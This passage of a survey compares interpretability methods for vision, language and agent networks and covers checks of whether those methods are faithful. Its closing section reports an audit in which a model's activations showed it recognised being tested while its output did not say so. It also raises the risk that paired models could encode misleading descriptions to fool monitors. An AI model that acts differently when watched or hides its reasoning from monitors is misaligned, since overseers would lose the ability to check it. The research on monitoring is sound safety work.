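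*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that even in models trained to match images with text, the extracted features tend to be active only for images or only for text. It proposes that a shared feature should have the same average squared activation in both modalities, and adds a penalty to the SAE's training when the two averages differ.

Sparsity can cause the split. Suppose the image of a dog has the vector $(1, 0.5)$ and the word "dog" has $(1, -0.5)$. An SAE could learn one feature for each vector. Each input would then need only one active feature, but the two inputs would share none. The SAE could instead learn a "dog" feature $(1, 0)$, an "image" feature $(0, 1)$ and a "text" feature $(0, -1)$. This is a better explanation, but each input now needs two active features, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

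*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) proves that a better-aligned dictionary exists whenever matching images and texts have similar enough vectors. This dictionary needs at most one more active feature per input, as in the example. However, the theorem allows one extra dictionary entry for every image-text pair, so on its own it does not guarantee that the shared features stand for general concepts instead of individual pairs. The paper's training method encourages sharing by rewarding the autoencoder when matching images and texts activate the same features.

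*SAVERA* (2026) also uses a shared encoder with separate decoders, and trains the features of adapted image tokens to match those of captions. Because its training objective, like VISTA's, rewards alignment, finding shared features afterwards is weak evidence that the original networks had them.

### Labels from CLIP's text encoder

CLIP gives researchers a cheaper source of labels because its training already puts images and text in one space. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues introduced TextSpan, which describes the attention heads in CLIP's vision encoder. It records what a head adds to the final image vector for many images, then searches a large list of phrases for the one that accounts for most of the variation. It removes that phrase's direction and repeats the search. If $c_i$ is the head's contribution for image $i$, measured from its average, the first phrase is the one whose text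 vector $t$ maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{(c_i\cdot t)^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2}$$

For example, suppose the head's contributions are $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. A phrase about colour at $(1,0)$ scores 18, and a phrase about shape at $(0,1)$ scores 2. The method would label the head "colour" first, and the colour direction accounts for 90% of the variation.

The search can return only phrases on the list, so a head that responds to something not listed gets the closest available label, which may be misleading. The method also assumes that a head's output already fits CLIP's final space, which is more plausible in late layers than in early ones.

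DINOv2 was trained without captions, so its representations are not aligned with text. For such models, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained linear maps from the models' components to CLIP's space, where text can label them. The resulting labels depend on what CLIP represents. If DINOv2 represents two textures differently but CLIP represents them the same way, the labels will not distinguish them.

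### Using the language model as a probe

In models that answer questions about images, the language model has already learned to extract information from image tokens. The logit lens can turn late activations into words, but it works poorly on image tokens as they enter the language model. A variant that compares them with the vocabulary's input embeddings works better there, but mostly names the object. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, instead approximate the language model's answer to a chosen question with a linear function:

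$$z_t = w_t^{\top}J\,(\bar v - \bar v_0)$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average of an object's image tokens, $\bar v_0$ is the same average over a set of sample images, and $w_t$ is the output vector for word $t$. The matrix $J$ describes how small changes to the image tokens affect the activations from which the model predicts its answer. The label is the word with the highest $z_t$. $J$ depends on the question, so the same tokens can give "taxi" when the question is about the object and "yellow" when it is about the object's colour.

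The table shows how often each method picked the correct option out of four. The linear probe needed labelled examples, while the new method used unlabelled images.

| Method | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 55.0% | 63.6% | 51.9% | 80.3% | 86.8% |
| Input-embedding lens | 51.7% | 64.5% | 41.3% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 72.5% | 78.9% | 65.5% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
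| The full model's own answer | 90.0% | 89.5% | 74.2% | 90.2% | 82.3% |

The probe named objects more accurately than the model it was supposed to explain, so it must have used information that the model did not use in its answers. De Senneville and colleagues' method is more closely connected to what the model does, and unlike VISTA, it leaves the model unchanged.

The original linear approximation depended too much on a constant term that made "blue" about 33 times as likely as "red" for any object. Without that term, it sometimes gave "taxi" as a colour. De Senneville and colleagues fixed both problems by using the constant term only to choose a list of plausible answers. The gap between 72.5% and 90.0% on colour suggests that a single linear map still misses part of how the model answers.

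### Can text labels explain agents?

Robot policies built from language models are the most direct way to try text labels on agents. Häon and colleagues steered one such policy, OpenVLA, using neurons linked to the words "fast" and "slow". Those links remained useful after the model had learned to output movements. The policy kept the language model's vocabulary, so no one had to train a map between modalities.

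The CoinRun agent has no ready-made vocabulary for labeling its features. One could describe its screens in words and compare its activations with a language model's, but a caption such as "a player next to a buzzsaw" leaves out the exact distance the agent needs to decide whether to jump. Image and text models already differ most on fine distinctions like this, so text labels would probably fit the agent's features for coins and enemies better than those for its policy or value. A dictionary shared between two agents looks more promising, since both can receive exactly the same screens.

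## How can one tell whether a transferred method is right?

A method moved to a new domain will usually produce a readable result, even if that result is wrong about the network. Researchers can check it by running the method on a network with random weights, comparing the method with a simpler one, or changing the input to see whether the network reacts as the explanation predicts. Each test catches only some errors. Several popular scores are nearly as high for random networks as for trained ones, so a high score in a new domain means little without such a comparison.

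### Plausible maps of breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared attribution maps for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. On one malignant scan, every map made for a specific category highlighted the lesion. They then removed patches from many scans in order of importance and averaged the network's confidence as they did so. A lower score means a better map. Two methods scored 0.336, another scored 0.417, and a random order scored 0.512. Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their gradients, tied for the best score, although its map of the malignant scan was more spread out than the others and someone choosing by eye would probably have preferred a more concentrated map.

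People tend to judge an explanation by how they would do the task themselves, so they expect a map of a negative film review to highlight "terrible". But a list of negative words would also pick out "terrible", with no network involved.

### Networks with random weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced sanity checks for attribution maps. According to Poolpol and colleagues, they found that some methods can be insensitive to a network's weights or to the labels it learned from. If a map of an owl looks the same after the learned weights are replaced with random ones, it shows what is in the photograph, as an edge detector would, and not what the network learned. Huber and colleagues used the same idea to test Atari maps. Passing such a test shows only that a map depends on the weights, which can also be true of a wrong map.

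Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of check on text, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights of the same mean and variance. Only some of the copies kept the learned word embeddings. They also included each network as it was before training. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random vector for each word every time it appeared.

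A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE. To score each explanation, a language model read passages with certain words marked and judged whether the marks showed where the feature was active. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Random networks were also far closer to the trained network than to the control on measures of reconstruction. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

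The SAEs found real but trivial features in the random networks. One responded to the word "small" and another to "tasks". A third responded to "Christian" both in Hans Christian Andersen's name and in "Christian leaders".

An untrained network can contain such features because it passes on structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of feature directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

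$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same few features are still active, but along new directions, and an SAE can find them there. This argument applies only to the linear steps of a network. In small experiments, random networks with non-linear steps seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

A measure of how many different words activate a feature did separate the networks. If $p_v$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $v$, the measure is the entropy

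$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one active equally on "growth", "profit", "trade" and "jobs" has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but not in the random ones. Only the trained network had features that responded to many different words and still received accurate explanations.

Heap and colleagues conclude only that average explanation scores cannot show whether SAEs learn anything from trained networks. The finding depends on the network. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that such scores separated random from trained one-layer transformers, and the gap was also wider in the smaller Pythia models than in the larger ones.

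The result of the random-network check may also depend on the domain. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse in a way that matches its meaning, since a word like "serendipitous" is rare and carries its own concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't have to be rare. If this is right, the check is harder to pass on text than on chess, and a pass in one domain isn't equivalent to a pass in the other.

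Jenner and colleagues' probe for later chess moves and Ahmed and colleagues' procedure for naming a robot policy's features both clearly passed the check. Both tested for information about what would happen next, which a random network is unlikely to represent.

Comparing a trained model with one that has random weights doesn't help with tests based on behaviour, because an untrained language model predicts text so badly that replacing its activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction cannot make its predictions meaningfully worse.

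### Dictionaries with random directions

A researcher can also randomise the SAE instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Every SAE had the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with one finding only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

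Some features are far rarer than others in real networks. When the artificial data reproduced this imbalance, all four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that a dictionary is right, even on data made to suit the method.

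Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with ones partly frozen at random values. Freezing the decoder fixes each feature's direction, and freezing the encoder largely fixes which inputs activate the feature. A milder version lets each direction change during training but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

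The mild version came close to full training, with an explained variance of 0.79 compared with 0.85 for one type of SAE, and an explanation score of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for another. However, it has more freedom than "random" suggests. If $r$ is the starting direction, training can turn it into

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to $r$. The direction can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature that the starting point had nothing to do with. With the directions completely frozen, explained variance fell to 0.58, so learning them clearly helps reconstruction.

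The results for completely frozen directions are more worrying. In one comparison, classifiers that used a single feature to recognise a concept were 70% accurate whether the directions were frozen or trained, compared with 50% for guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

Frozen SAEs also did fairly well at editing facts. The RAVEL benchmark copies selected feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. Trained SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74, the mild version scored up to 0.78, and SAEs with frozen directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. The benchmark trains a mask that chooses which features to copy, so some of the success may come from the mask rather than the features.

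Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. On images, Olson and colleagues tested how closely features match groups of categories, and their test distinguished SAE features from random directions. But those directions had no trained encoder, so they are easier to beat than SAEs with frozen directions.

The network's own neurons are an even simpler alternative. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in language models without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Individual channels had already beaten SAEs on a small Sokoban agent, but the result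 is more surprising for language models, where researchers adopted SAEs because single neurons seemed to represent too many things at once.

### How noisy are the benchmarks?

A score is only useful for comparing SAEs if it stays stable when nothing has changed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. The audit ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs must differ by about

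$$2.78\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before one can be 95% confident that the difference is real.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classify text from one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Classify text from one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Remove a false association, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
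| Disrupt one category only, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Many of the gaps between trained and frozen SAEs on the five-dataset test were below 0.035, so a single run could not have established them.

A test with low noise can still be invalid. The test for false associations starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. The test then removes the SAE features most closely linked to gender and measures how much the classifier's bias shrinks. When it removed 500 features, the score fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. The test that disrupts one category showed the same decline, and Chanin advises against using either test.

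The audit also compared four versions of one SAE design, each trained from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably separated the versions, and four of those measured only reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best with each seed. This is a problem for anyone adapting an SAE to a new domain, because that work is largely choosing between similar settings.

Most of these tests also depend on language. RAVEL needs facts about cities, and the explanation test needs passages of text. Someone working on images or robots would have to build replacements. Each replacement would have its own noise level, which they could measure by running the test repeatedly on one SAE.

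### What masking adds to the input

Masking tests remove parts of an input, but they also add artifacts that depend on the domain. A black patch adds a dark shape with sharp edges to a photograph. Silencing part of an audio recording creates a gap and abrupt changes in sound. In EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, masking can disturb rhythms and the relations between electrodes. Removing a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a film review, in which case the network's changed answer is correct for the altered text.

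In the breast-scan study, the way patches were removed changed the results. When Poolpol and colleagues filled patches with black, every interpretability method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and so did a random order. Their "black" was a value far outside the range in the scans, so the network probably reacted to the strange patches wherever they were. The much clearer differences described earlier came from blocking the transformer's attention to each patch. The same technique can block attention to a word, so it is one of the few removal methods that image and text transformers share.

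Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, propose testing the masking method as well as the map. Their own method takes its replacement values from an adversarial copy of the input. The copy starts close to the original, and each step changes it slightly in the direction that raises the network's error $L$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ keeps every entry within a small distance of the original. To mask a part, AIM replaces it with the same part of the adversarial copy. The table shows which attribution method ranked most faithful under AIM, under interpolation from neighbouring values, and under replacement with zeros. "Absolute" means the map ignores whether a score is positive or negative.

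| Input | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio, waveform | Gradient (absolute) | Integrated gradients (absolute) | Integrated gradients (absolute) |
| Audio, spectrogram | SmoothGrad (absolute) | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by location | SmoothGrad-squared | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| EEG, by time | SmoothGrad-squared | Gradient × input (absolute) | Integrated gradients |
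| EEG, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

In all six rows, the method that scored best under AIM differed from the one that scored best under either of the other masking methods. Integrated gradients, which often uses a reference of zeros, scored best in three rows when the masking used zeros and in none under AIM. AIM builds its adversarial copy from gradients, and the methods that scored best under it all use gradients without multiplying them by the input. Each masking method may therefore favour maps that represent missing input in a similar way, much as SARFA's scores on Atari depended on whether the map and the test both used noise.

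Hsieh and colleagues also tested random maps to decide which masking method to trust. Masking from the top or the bottom of a random ranking should do equal damage, and AIM generally came closer to this than the other two methods. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top and bottom tenths of a random ranking are both random, and the difference in damage between them averages out to zero for any masking method. Any difference measured in a finite test could be noise rather than bias.

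The study's other check was whether the attribution methods ranked the same when masking began with the most relevant parts as when it began with the least relevant. AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of feature (5 of 9 for images, 8 of 12 for audio and 17 of 27 for EEG). A masking method that leaves useful information behind can also be consistent, so consistency is not proof either. The study did not include text, where such tiny changes would have to be made to embeddings.

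### Changing the game, the picture or the sentence

Researchers can avoid masking artefacts by making a change that could have occurred naturally. Games are best suited to this because their own software can redraw the screen, as it did when Atrey and colleagues moved an object. A researcher can then let the agent play on to see what it does differently. On photographs, an inpainting model can replace a zebra with background, but the background is made up and may contain traces of the edit. Sentences are the easiest to edit. Swapping "France" for "Italy" takes no special software, although the two words also differ in frequency and associations.

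Games also offer the best ground truth about the task. In chess or Sokoban, software can work out which moves succeed, so a researcher can check whether a supposed plan would work. Text contains many known facts, such as which language people speak in Paris. Ordinary photographs offer little beyond labels and outlines, so M4 planted patches in them. The best ground truth about features comes from artificial activations, but a method that works on those may still fail on a real network.

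Knowing the right answer to a task does not reveal how the network reached it. Even an edit that changes the output as predicted can mislead, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, explain with a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose a layer has two activations $(a, b)$. The first records a concept, but no later layer reads it. The second can change the output, but is zero on all normal inputs. One input gives $(-1, 0)$ and another gives $(1, 0)$. A researcher who patches only along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gets

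$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1)$$

The second activation was zero in both original runs but is now 1, so the output changes. The patch changed the output through a route the network does not normally use. Redundancy can cause the opposite error, in which removing something the network uses has no effect.

In their survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues count a successful targeted edit as moderate evidence about a mechanism. Stronger evidence also includes meaningful changes to the input, controls for the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction errors, and tests of alternative routes. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban study is unusually strong by that standard because they predicted the effects of edits from the weights.

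### Turning activations into text

A warning system can be useful without a full explanation of the mechanism. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand networks fully towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may become a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. The team therefore wants to inspect activations directly.

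One tool for this is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description. As with SAEs, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle learn wording that works as a code but misleads a human reader.

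The descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that someone was testing it, although its output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the audit findings with independent methods, and these checks are more convincing than the descriptions alone.

Developers can test a monitor by measuring how much misbehaviour it catches and how often it raises a false alarm, even if they cannot confirm every description. Lindsey says it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.
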